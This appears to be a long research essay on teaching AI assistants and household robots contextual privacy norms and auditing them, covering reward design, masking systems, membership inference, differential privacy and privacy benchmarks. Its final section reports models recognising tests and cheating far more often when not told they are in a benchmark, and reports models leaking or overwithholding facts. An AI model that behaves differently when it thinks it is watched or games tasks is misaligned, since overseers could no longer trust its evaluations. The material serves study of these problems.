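The model then acts on the result. Suppose a repair robot is about to send its firm a report from the client's kitchen. It would list the corroded pipe as information about the house that the firm needs for the repair, and include it. It would list the father's medicine as health information that the firm does not need, and leave it out. In a test of AI assistants that write messages, this method cut the rate at which GPT-4o leaked sensitive information from 33.06% to 8.32%.

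A model can only fill in the five parameters if it has the facts. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) identifies ambiguous context as a crucial barrier to good privacy judgments. The plumber's video is ambiguous throughout, because nothing in it shows whether the man at the back agreed to be there. The prompt could tell the model to ask, but that would only help if someone knew the answer.

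The evidence is mixed for simpler prompts, which just tell a model to take care with privacy. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes research in which such prompts led models to share everything or nothing. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with newer models. In all six commercial models tested, a privacy prompt added 4 to 11 percentage points to the share of responses that leaked nothing and left out nothing necessary. However, some models also left out necessary information more often. With the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked less often but omitted necessary information in 16.5% of its responses, up from 10.8%.

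### Rewarding a model for sharing the right things

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) used this technique to teach language models what to disclose. The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) includes the study and describes its method in full.

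GPT-4 wrote the training data. Each example started from a type of message, a setting such as healthcare or family life, and one of three transmission principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent. GPT-4 turned these into a task for an assistant, invented the personal details the assistant would see, and marked each detail as required for the task or inappropriate to share. Lan and colleagues trained on 590 examples, used 66 to pick the best version of each model, and kept 73 for testing.

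The model first writes out its reasoning about each detail and then its answer. A program searches the answer for keywords and calculates the reward:

*R* = |*A*ₚ| / |*A*| − |*D*ₚ| / |*D*|

Here *A* is the set of required keywords and *D* is the set of restricted keywords. *A*ₚ and *D*ₚ are the subsets of each that appear in the answer. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The model writes several answers for each task, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

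Suppose the repair robot's report should contain four facts about the leak, and that the restricted details are the father's medicine and the family argument:

| What the robot reports | Required | Restricted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four facts only | 4/4 | 0/2 | 1 |
| Everything | 4/4 | 2/2 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0/4 | 0/2 | 0 |
| Three of the facts and the medicine | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 |

An empty report scores no higher than one that reveals everything, so a model can't score well by refusing to answer. But the last row is troubling, because a report that reveals the father's medicine scores higher than an empty one. The formula lets useful facts offset a leak, and few people would accept that trade-off from a plumber. A developer can change the weights, but must then decide how much discretion is worth.

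The training worked well for so few examples. The table shows the percentage of test answers that met each standard before and after training, for three of the six models:

| Model | No restricted details | All required details | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9 → 75.0 | 62.5 → 67.2 | 29.7 → 48.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8 → 89.1 | 67.3 → 82.8 | 24.5 → 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6 → 78.1 | 67.2 → 64.1 | 37.5 → 50.0 |

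Most of the models also leaked less often on a separate benchmark. Still, the best of the six failed on more than a quarter of the test examples. Keywords are also a crude measure of leaks, because a robot that mentions "his heart pills" has disclosed the father's illness even if it never names the drug. The labels are a more serious weakness, because GPT-4 decided what was inappropriate to share without drawing on any person's expectations.

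Tamber and colleagues bring human judgment back into training. They recruited 599 annotators to compare pairs of AI-written messages in 1,350 invented scenarios. The annotators marked what each message leaked or left out, chose the better one, and explained why. During training, a second model uses these comments to compare new answers that the model being trained gives for the same scenario. *PrivAct* (2026) also trains contextual privacy into a model from preferences, but Tamber and colleagues object that its supervision comes from lists of sensitive items rather than human judgments.

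All this work concerns written messages, and most *PrivacyAlign* scenarios end in an email or a workplace chat. Nobody seems to have trained a robot this way, or used such a reward to choose which video a robot should learn from.

### Remembering individual choices

*EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the closest work on first-person video. Ten people wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses in daily life and recorded about 37 one-minute clips each, or 6.1 hours altogether. They then marked whatever they wanted hidden in frames from their own clips and explained why. Software had already divided each frame into regions, and any region the wearer left unmarked counted as "keep". This produced over 12,000 labelled regions per wearer on average, most of them "keep".

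The system processes a new frame in four steps:

1. It splits the frame into regions, and a vision-language model describes what each one reveals without judging whether it is private.
2. It looks up as many as three similar regions that this wearer has already ruled on.
3. Another model, trained on other wearers' choices, uses the description and those earlier rulings to score two options, "mask" and "keep".
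4. If the scores are far apart, the system takes the higher one. If they are close, it asks the wearer and stores the answer.

Wang and Zhang treated each wearer in turn as a newcomer, training the scoring model on the other nine. They worked through the newcomer's clips in order, assuming that the newcomer had confirmed the right choice for every earlier clip. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on regions to mask and regions to keep, was 91.93%. The system masked 84.42% of the regions that wearers wanted masked, but only 58.01% of its masks were correct, and the rest covered regions it should have left alone.

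The wearer's own history made the biggest difference. On the last fifth of each wearer's clips, balanced accuracy rose from 56.57% with no history, little better than chance, to 95.75% with all the wearer's earlier choices. By itself, training on the other nine wearers raised balanced accuracy over all the clips only slightly, from 74.59% to 76.17%.

One explanation is that the system mostly learned individual tastes, since a norm shared by the whole group should have carried over from nine wearers to the tenth. Some wearers' reasons fit this. One wanted their shaking legs hidden, and another was embarrassed about cracking their knuckles. But most wearers agreed about some things, such as the security code on a bank card, and the model may have handled those correctly before training. Ten people are also too few to show that no wider norm exists.

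Asking the wearer is more effective because the system's scores identify doubtful cases fairly well. Of the 5% of decisions with the closest scores, 39.64% would have been wrong without the wearer's answer, compared with 15.94% of decisions picked at random. However, 5% of 12,000 regions is 600 questions about 37 minutes of video. Tracking an object from frame to frame would avoid many repeated questions, but Wang and Zhang simulated the answers from existing labels, so nobody knows how many questions a real wearer would tolerate.

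### Learning from corrections at home

A household robot could learn from people's reactions as it works. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, propose that such a robot should choose its behaviour to maximise the total over time of

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* *C*(*s*, *I*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward for getting on with the task, *C* is a privacy cost, *s* is the situation, including the subject, sender, recipient and type of information, *a* is the robot's action, and *I* is what the robot has inferred. The number *λ* is how much this user cares about privacy compared with usefulness. Later rewards can count for less than immediate ones.

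The cost covers the robot's inferences as well as its actions. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot notices a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and infers that someone has diabetes. The robot would learn the cost from instructions ("Never look at the documents on my desk"), corrections after a mistake, and hints, such as someone lowering their voice or turning the robot to face the wall.

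This is a proposal, and the paper has no experiments. It suits norms that nobody can state in advance, because people often recognise a breach when they see one. But *λ* reflects the user's preferences, so a householder who cares little about privacy would end up with a robot that is careless about guests' privacy too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who share a home can want opposite things, as when a parent wants a room monitored and a teenager doesn't, and they leave open how a robot should decide between them. The father in the plumber's footage is in a worse position than the teenager, because he isn't present when a robot trains on the recording and can't correct it.

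### Whose judgments to learn

Each of these methods reproduces the judgments of whoever supplied the labels. EgoVeil learns what the wearer wants hidden. Two of its wearers chose to mask the label on a pill bottle and leave the bottle in view, which would also work well for the father's medicine. But the plumber may not bother to mask the label, since the illness isn't his and he earns money from the footage. In a survey on camera glasses, Wang and colleagues found that bystanders wanted stronger protections than wearers would provide, especially in sensitive settings, which gives some reason to expect wearers' labels to be too permissive.

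A developer has at least five places to get labels. For the moment when the father walks through the shot, with the recording on its way to a data company, they would probably give these results:

| Source of labels | Label for the father | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer | Keep, unless the plumber is unusually careful | Nothing in the shot embarrasses the plumber |
| The bystander | Whatever the father prefers | Only he knows whether he minds |
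| Surveys | Mask | Most people object to an outside company getting a bystander's data |
| Written rules | Mask unless he agreed | A tradesperson needs permission to pass on a household's private matters |
| Law | Mask unless the company has a legal basis | The father is identifiable, and regulators doubt that legitimate interests cover such training |

Three of the five lean towards masking him, but they would no longer agree if the details changed. If the recording shows only his slippers and his unsteady walk, data protection law may not apply, as long as nobody can identify him. He might still mind that more than a shot of his face. If he is delighted to be in the film, his own label and the written rule both change to "keep", while a model trained on average survey answers would still mask him unless its input showed that he had agreed.

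Labels drawn from the law are public and have some authority. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward for complying with the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and HIPAA. But a model that learned only from the law would miss privacy norms the law doesn't cover. It would judge it acceptable for the dinner guest to film the medicine and send the clip to a friend.

Bystanders know best what bystanders expect, but real ones are hard to find, and those who volunteer may be unusually relaxed about cameras. A practical substitute would be to show people staged scenes and ask them to answer as the person in the background. Participants in the household-robot study similarly answered as the people in the scripts. A developer could assign the roles of plumber, client and father at random, as the American smart-home survey did with owners and bystanders.

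The people playing the father would still disagree with one another. In Tamber and colleagues' work, two annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked something. They suggest that such differences may be legitimate disagreement about norms, which a single reward would hide. If the reward follows the majority, a minority with a great deal to lose has no effect on the model. One of their reward models learned from the share of annotators who saw a leak, which preserves the disagreement, but a developer still has to decide how large a share is enough. For training footage, that share should be small. If a quarter of the people playing the father objected, the developer would lose only a few seconds of video by masking him, whereas keeping him in could do far more harm to someone like him.

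These sources can also serve different purposes. Bystanders' expectations, with the law as a further limit, could set the minimum protection for everyone in the footage, and the wearer's preferences could only add to it. The plumber could then hide his own tattoo but couldn't unmask his client's father. EgoVeil instead gives the wearer the final decision on every region, so a choice to keep a stranger's face has the same weight as a choice to keep the wearer's own coffee cup.

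### Withholding too much

Making a model more discreet can make it less helpful. When Microsoft researchers told one small model to reason about contextual integrity before answering, its helpfulness score fell from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 1.84. Tamber and colleagues penalised answers shorter than half the average length of two reference answers, because a model could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

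The choice of reward affected both leaks and omissions. Before training, one of the small models leaked in 56.1% of its responses and left out something necessary in 53.4%. With the keyword reward of Lan and colleagues, leaks fell to 38.3% but omissions rose to 61.5%. With the reward based on human comments, leaks fell to 28.6% and omissions fell slightly, to 51.2%. The annotators' explanations probably helped because they could show why a detail did or didn't belong in the message.

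A model that masks too much does little harm when a developer uses it to filter training footage, because robots lose very little when they train on somewhat less video. EgoVeil's many unnecessary masks would be tolerable there, provided they didn't cover the plumber's hands. In a finished robot, the same excessive caution could be dangerous. A care robot that treats everything about the father's health as secret might not tell his doctor that he has stopped taking his tablets.

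### Norms that change

Norms that a model has learned can go out of date, and those stored as text are the easiest to revise. When a wearer's new choice conflicts with an old one, EgoVeil marks the old record as inactive, without any retraining. A household can rewrite its rules, and the results from *LUDIUS* suggest that a capable model will follow the new version. Norms learned through a reward are harder to change. The dissertation suggests swapping the lists of required and restricted details, but the model then needs at least some further training.

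Easy revision has risks. A model that follows reversed rules will also follow bad ones, such as a landlord's instruction to report a tenant's visitors. If a memory updates with every choice, a wearer who keeps pressing "keep" because they are tired of questions can unintentionally teach the system that the neighbours don't mind. A developer could guard against this by keeping bystanders' original labels, with their dates, and requiring new evidence from bystanders before loosening the minimum.

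Zhang and colleagues raise the related problem that a robot may retain an inference about someone's health after the person has recovered or no longer wants the robot to know about the illness. An inference stored in a text file is easy to delete, but removing one from a model's weights without damaging the rest of the model is still a research problem.

### Recording people to learn when not to record them

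A model seems to need examples of private moments to learn which moments are private. The people who wore cameras for EgoVeil filmed on public transport and in restaurants, so strangers probably appear in the clips, and a researcher sat with each wearer while they reviewed the most sensitive parts. Scaling this up to thousands of homes would mean collecting the private footage that the system is supposed to keep from being collected.

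Tamber and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing every scenario, arguing that collecting real ones would violate people's privacy. One fault of the invented data was that the three models that wrote the scenarios produced so many about health that the researchers had to limit the number of medical cases in the dataset. But invented scenarios suit privacy norms well, because most of what decides whether a flow is appropriate can be put into words. People can judge "a plumber sends a company a video showing his client's father's medicine" from the description alone.

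A model also needs images to learn to recognise these things in a picture, but the images don't have to show anyone's real life. Volunteers can walk through a kitchen behind a plumber, and a prop bottle can carry a made-up name. EgoVeil already uses one model to describe the picture and another to judge the description, so a developer could train the first on staged video and the second on text.

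Staging can't cover everything, because people don't know in advance everything they will mind. EgoVeil's wearers sometimes noticed a private detail only on a second look, and anyone designing a set probably wouldn't have thought of the shaking legs. Some real footage would still be useful. A few households could agree to record themselves, with everyone at home helping to label the video, and delete it afterwards. That would still involve recording people in private, but with their agreement and on a much smaller scale than the datasets the filter would then clean.

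A smaller version of the problem remains once the system is in use. It has to process the image of the bottle to determine that the label is private, and if it is unsure, it shows the label to the wearer again. It then saves a description of what the region revealed, along with the decision to hide it. Wang and Zhang run their models locally to reduce the risk of leaks. Even so, the system's memory could become a catalogue of everything that a careful wearer and the people around them wanted to hide, and a developer would have to protect it at least as well as the video.

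## Checking that a trained agent respects the norms

Suppose the data company filters the plumber's recording and a robot developer trains a repair robot to be discreet. The plumber's client hears about it and asks the developer for proof. She could be asking for proof of any of three claims:

1. *Exclusion*: the developer left the footage of her father out of training.
2. *Non-retention*: the robot's model holds no facts about him that anyone could recover.
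3. *Conduct*: the robot acts appropriately with what it sees and remembers.

Evidence for one claim gives little support to the others. A model that never trained on the plumber's clip may still have learned the father's diagnosis from a visiting carer's recording. Even if it has memorized no facts about anyone, it can still read a pill label aloud to a neighbour.

### Records and audits

The best evidence of exclusion is a complete record of what went into training. A developer can store a fingerprint of every training file (a short code that changes if the file changes), log which files are used at each step, and save copies of the weights along the way. An auditor with access to these records can search them for the plumber's upload. To test whether the log is complete, the auditor can pick a stretch of training at random, rerun it from a saved copy of the weights using only the listed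 files, and compare the result with the next saved copy. A difference larger than rounding error suggests that the developer also used other data.

Fingerprints only match exact copies, so they fail if someone crops or recompresses the video. The auditor would then have to search by appearance. A model trained to match clips from the same place, like the one Li and colleagues tested in EgoPrivacy, could help find the client's kitchen. But that test covered only 131 scenes, and a search through many thousands of kitchens would make more mistakes. Hub Labs also strips location and identity details from HubEgo-100K to protect wearers, and those details would have made the search easier.

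Many developers start from another company's pretrained model, so their own records cover only the fine-tuning. The father may have been in the pretraining data. An audit to check that he was excluded also has to examine the first company's records, and that company may have bought its footage from somebody else.

The client can't do any of this herself. She needs the developer to admit an auditor, or a court or regulator to order it.

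### Membership inference and its errors

An outsider with no records can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular example was in its training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on. In one strong version, the outsider trains many similar models, some with the example and some without, and judges which group the target model resembles more.

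The result depends heavily on the false positive rate, the share of unused examples that the attack wrongly flags. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that average accuracy is a poor measure of whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. They proposed counting how many training examples an attack catches while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of unused ones. Most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard, and their own attack was ten times more powerful at low false positive rates.

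To see why the rate matters, suppose an auditor tests 100,000 clips, of which a developer used 1,000, and the attack catches half of those:

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 9,900 | 5% |
| 1% | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 99 | 83% |

(The table flatters the stricter tests, since an attack that makes fewer false accusations usually catches fewer real cases too.)

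Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, offer a method that can be added to existing attacks to bound the expected share of wrong flags. With a bound of 10%, an auditor who flags 500 clips should expect no more than about 50 mistakes. That would suit a regulator examining a whole dataset, but the client would still not know whether her father's clip was one of the mistakes.

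*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed that attacks also often flag examples that were never in the training data but closely resemble ones that were. A developer accused in court could use this to discredit the auditor. The problem must be acute for video, where thousands of frames show the same kitchen. It matters less if the client only wants to know whether *some* recording of her kitchen went into training, provided the attack isn't reacting to a different kitchen with the same cupboards.

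*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) raises a more basic difficulty. An outsider can't fairly accuse a developer without knowing how often the attack would flag a clip the developer didn't use. Measuring that rate requires a copy of the same model trained without the clip, which an outsider normally can't get. The paper allows exceptions for watermarked data, successful extraction of the data itself, and examples that somebody planted at random.

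Random planting could work for a repair firm that keeps video only to settle disputes and suspects that someone has trained a model on it. Before storing each video, the firm adds one of 1,000 small patterns to the picture, chosen at random and kept secret. Later it makes 1,000 versions of the video, one with each pattern, and ranks them by the suspect model's error, lowest first. If the model never trained on the video, the chosen pattern is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Treating first place as evidence of training therefore has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which the firm knows without training any models itself. However, the firm must be able to measure the suspect model's error, and the test may miss a model that trained on the video without learning the pattern.

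These attacks work on robots. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents the first systematic study of them on models that turn camera images and instructions into movement. It tests attacks on single samples and on whole sequences of actions, using signals such as the size of the model's action errors and how those errors change over time. Attacks that used only the robot's actions performed strongly. A gripper's movements can evidently help to show that a demonstration was in the training data, even though they are unlikely to reveal details such as the words on a medicine label. According to the paper, such attacks could expose whether the training data included particular users or routines, and could also help outsiders audit where a developer's data came from.

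A successful membership inference attack with a known error rate is evidence that a developer trained on a clip. An unsuccessful one may mean only that the model learned little from the clip or that the attack was weak. So an outsider can sometimes establish that the father's footage was used in training, but can't rule it out.

### Extraction tests and planted facts

The obvious test for non-retention is to try to extract the facts from the trained model. If the model predicts video, a tester can give it the first second of a training clip and compare what it generates with what happened next. If a robot talks, the tester can show it the client's kitchen with the label blanked out and ask what the father takes. Models have repeated personal details from their training data, so a developer has good reason to run such tests before release.

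The model may name the right drug by guessing a common one, so the tester needs a second set of kitchens that the developer kept out of training. If the model does equally well on both sets, it is guessing. For a robot that only moves an arm, the tester should also train a small classifier to identify names or faces from the model's internal signals, because somebody might later attach the same weights to a system that can speak.

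Planted facts make the test more precise. The developer films a volunteer with a prop bottle that carries a random six-digit number, adds the clip to the training data, and afterwards ranks all million possible numbers by how likely the model finds each one in that scene. A common measure is

exposure = log₂(*N*) − log₂(*rank*)

where *N* is the number of possibilities. If the planted number comes first out of a million, the exposure is about 20 bits, and anyone who can query the model in the same way can recover it. If it comes halfway down, the exposure is 1 bit, which is what chance would typically produce. By planting some numbers once and others 50 times, the developer can also learn how the risk grows with repeated appearances.

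Suppose the developer plants 300 facts and can recover none. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the developer can be 95% confident that the true recovery rate is below 1%. But this bound applies only to facts like the planted ones and attacks like the one the developer tried. The father's unsteady walk is nothing like a six-digit number, and later attacks may be better. Recovering a planted fact proves that the agent retained it, but failing to recover any is only modest evidence that the agent retained nothing.

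### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy covers every possible attack, including those that nobody has invented. It applies to the training process, not to one finished model. A randomised training process *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

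Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^*ε*, apart from a small allowance *δ*. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each record can move the model's weights at each training step and then adding random noise.

Take *ε* = 1 and *δ* = one in a million, and let *S* be all the models that name the father's drug when shown his kitchen. Suppose a model trained without his clip would do so 1% of the time by guessing. Since *e*¹ is about 2.72, a model trained with the clip would do so at most 2.72% of the time, plus a negligible amount for *δ*. With *ε* = 8, the multiplier is 2,981 and the bound rises above 100%, so it no longer limits how often the model names the drug. If a developer advertises differential privacy without giving *ε*, readers therefore can't tell how much protection it provides.

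The bound also limits membership inference. At *ε* = 1, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of training records. An auditor can use the same relationship to check the *ε* a developer claims. If an attack identifies 50% of planted records with a false positive rate of 1%, then, leaving aside *δ* and sampling error, *ε* must be at least ln(0.50/0.01), or about 3.9, so a claim of *ε* = 1 would be wrong.

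### One clip and one person

The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. Suppose a developer treats each clip as a record and achieves *ε* = 0.1, which sounds very strict. If the father appears in *k* clips, removing him means removing them one at a time, and each removal can change the probability by another factor of *e*^0.1. His own *ε* is therefore 0.1*k*:

| Clips showing the father | His *ε* | Limit on the 1% chance of naming his drug |
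|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 3 | 20% |
| 50 | 5 | None (the formula gives 148%) |

The allowance *δ* grows too, but adds less than 0.2 percentage points here.

A plumber's visit could yield 30 short clips. The developer could instead treat everything from one wearer as a single record, which protects the plumber completely but protects the father only in the plumber's footage. If a carer and a neighbour also wear cameras, the father is in three records without anyone knowing it. To protect him as a person, the developer would have to find every clip that shows him, perhaps by running face recognition on all the footage, which raises a privacy problem of its own. Grouping clips by household is a reasonable compromise. It covers footage of the medicine on the counter even when the father is out of the room, but doesn't cover footage of him in a café.

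Noise also tends to hurt learning, especially on rare examples, which developers pay for when they want variety. The study of attacks on robot models found that reducing leakage without making the robot worse at its tasks was "non-trivial". No developer appears to have published a person-level guarantee for a large robot model trained on first-person video.

### A small epsilon and an appropriate flow

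Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider list differential privacy among the tools that researchers at the 2026 symposium explored alongside community norms and professional obligations. Differential privacy can't replace the norms, because its formula contains no sender, recipient or transmission principle. For example, a nursing robot and a warehouse robot trained by the same process on the faceless footage from the hospital ward would have the same *ε*, though patients might accept one and resent the other.

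The bound also doesn't cover what happened before training, such as the plumber's upload, and it doesn't stop a model from learning a general ability, such as recognising from a stranger's walk that they have had a stroke. Some appropriate flows also need a lot of information about one person. For example, a care robot that tells the father's doctor about his missed tablets should depend heavily on the father's data.

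### Unlearning

If the client discovers the footage after training, she may ask the developer to remove its influence from the model. The reliable way is to retrain from scratch without the footage, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. A developer can reduce this work in advance by training separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, so that only one part needs retraining. Other methods use less computation by adjusting the trained model's weights to weaken the footage's influence.

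It is hard to show that an adjustment worked. Ideally the adjusted model would be indistinguishable from one that never trained on the clip, but the developer usually has no such model for comparison. Testers instead use membership inference and extraction, which are subject to the errors described above. Unlearning also doesn't change copies of the old weights that other companies have already downloaded.

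### Tests of conduct for text assistants

Most tests of an agent's conduct concern assistants that read and write text. ConfAIde, from 2023, used targeted questions to test whether language models could judge which information flows were appropriate. It is now too easy for the better models. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) reports that Gemini and GPT-5 models can complete it without leaking a secret. PrivacyLens, from 2024, had models carry out tasks such as drafting an email. It is best known for showing that models often made disclosures they had correctly called inappropriate.

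CIMemories (2025) tests assistants that remember their users. It pairs detailed, invented personal profiles with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord, and labels whether each fact would be appropriate to share for each task. Medical history, for instance, doesn't belong in the loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69% for leading models of the time.

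The risk grows with use. In *It Takes Two* (2026), researchers measured the share of inappropriate facts that a small model had leaked at least once as it completed more CIMemories tasks. After 48 tasks, the share was about 26% for the untrained model, 21% for one trained with the keyword-reward method of Lan and colleagues, and below 5% for one trained with the researchers' own method. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports the same upward trend in office assistants and tool-using agents, both of which broke the norms more often with memory than without it. A repair robot that passes its test on delivery may therefore do worse after a year of visits.

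*Privacy Collapse* (2026) also found that harmless-looking fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging what information is appropriate to share in a given context. A model fine-tuned to be more helpful might, for example, bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Robot developers routinely fine-tune a general model to fit a particular machine, so they should test the version they ship rather than rely on results for the original model.

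In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 invented workplace scenarios. In each scenario, several coworkers share an AI system that has to make a decision, such as whether a hospital can discharge a patient. Each fact has one label for whether the decision needs it and another for which coworkers may know it. Every scenario has a valid solution that involves no improper disclosure.

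Even with strong privacy instructions, between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed. This range overstates the problem because a run failed if it leaked a single fact or missed a necessary one, and the scoring rules made failure certain when one agent served everybody. The rates for individual facts are more informative. With a single agent, GPT-6 Astra used 19.3% of the inappropriate facts in at least one of three runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 used 40.3%. With a separate agent for each colleague, the rates fell to 11.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 11.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, but the agents also gathered fewer of the facts they needed.

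The leak rate depended heavily on the kind of fact. A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol leaked 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, and 42.9% of facts that only seemed relevant. A repair robot that behaved the same way would almost never report the family argument, but it might well report that it had to move the father's heart pills to reach the valve.

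Two of the methods for teaching or prompting models to respect norms had problems in this test. The small model that Tamber and colleagues trained on human comments used 76.2% of the inappropriate facts, far more than the larger general models. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker, applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, cut its use of inappropriate facts from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts in the result also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%. Agents given a memory sent each other fewer inappropriate facts, but facts reached the wrong colleagues' agents more often once the stored notes were counted.

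Human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the labels for what a task needed and 80.6% of the labels for who may know a fact. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the labels, but too few to explain a 40% error rate.

### Tests of conduct for embodied agents

Far fewer tests concern agents in physical spaces. *LUDIUS* tests whether household robots follow written rules. Shen and colleagues tested sixteen models on EAPrivacy, a benchmark that measures whether models can work out the norms themselves. It has more than 400 scenarios in over 60 settings, such as homes and offices, but describes them in structured text, so it doesn't test visual perception.

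In one set of scenarios, the right action depends on what is happening in the room. Cleaning an office is fine when it is empty and wrong during a private meeting. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the best of three actions 59% of the time. In another set, the model first receives clues that someone wants an object kept private, such as a hidden gift, and then an order to move everything on the desk. The models' plans interfered with the private object in 71% to 98% of trials. (The paper's abstract says "up to 86%", but its results go higher.)

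These results show the same gap between words and actions as PrivacyLens. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, picked an acceptable action every time when the researchers offered it three options. When it had to write its own plan, it interfered with the private object in 78% of trials. Part of the gap is due to the multiple-choice format, because two of the three options were acceptable. The scoring for plans is also strict, because moving a wrapped gift doesn't necessarily reveal it to anyone.

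Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, replaced the text with pictures, video and sound from a simulator. They tested 12 models that process images as well as text, on three kinds of problem:

| Problem | What the model has to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Find the private object among up to 20 items | Most models did much worse as clutter increased |
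| Social setting | Choose the action that people rated most appropriate | Best model right 65% of the time |
| Conflicting order | Pick both acceptable actions and leave out the one that breaks a confidence | Best model right 51% of the time; chance is 14% |

One of the conflicting orders resembles something that could be said in the client's kitchen. Someone says they don't want the children to see their pill bottles. Another person, unaware of this, then tells the robot to carry everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 51%, and most of the other models scored below 20%. Several of those usually selected all three actions, including the one that exposed the private object. Replacing the audio with text made little difference, so poor audio recognition wasn't the cause.

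Many of the failures in cluttered scenes occurred because the models couldn't see the objects clearly. With closer views, most models found about 80% of the private objects, although several also flagged more harmless ones. People given the same pictures were almost always right. A robot may therefore have to move closer to a medicine and read its label before it can tell that it shouldn't have inspected it.

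I would not read the 65% as a measure of how often robots respect norms. The correct answers in the social settings came from ratings that Shen and colleagues had collected from five PhD-level raters familiar with American norms, which is a weak basis for a norm. Some mistakes also concerned manners, such as talking to a resident who is on the phone. The pill bottles are a better test because the owner states the expectation outright.

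Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and the newest models may do considerably better. But neither study involved a real robot, and there seems to be no published test of contextual integrity with one in an occupied home. The studies also did not track information from a robot's camera, through its memory, to a particular recipient months later.

### How small error rates add up

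A respectable success rate for single decisions can mean frequent failure overall. EgoVeil, the masking system by Wang and Zhang, caught 84.42% of the regions that wearers wanted hidden. If a clip contains ten such regions and the system masks each one independently with that probability, the chance that it masks all ten is

0.8442¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

So 82% of clips with ten private regions would still show at least one of them. To mask all ten in 90% of clips, the system would need to mask each region about 99% of the time.

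Real errors aren't independent. If all ten regions show the same bottle from the same angle, the system will probably mask all of them or none, so the chance of masking all ten could be as high as 84%. If they show a face, a bank card, a letter and seven other unrelated things, the chance is closer to 18%.

A household robot that makes 20 privacy-relevant decisions a day could pass a test of 400 scenarios without a mistake and still breach a privacy norm about once a week. By the rule of three, its true error rate could be as high as 0.75%. This estimate assumes that the test scenarios resemble the situations the robot meets in the home, and no current model comes close to a perfect score on these tests.

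### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in a home. In 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the institute's summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

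Even if the model considered that it might be in a test, this may not have changed its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure by Anthropic, the model's developer. Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema fairly objects that this doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

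In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it tested cheating on tasks, not privacy. Still, it is a reason to suspect that a good score on a privacy test may overstate how discreet a new model is in a real home, especially if the test uses a computer-generated kitchen that the model might recognize as a test.

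Developers can measure whether an agent behaves differently when told it is being tested by running each privacy scenario with and without a statement that it is a test. They can also stage ordinary-looking visits in real houses with volunteers who know about the experiment, and check a sample of the messages that deployed robots send. Checking deployed robots' messages is the most realistic method, but it lets the checker read messages about people's homes. A program that runs on the robot and reports only suspected breaches would expose less.

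### What the developer could tell the client

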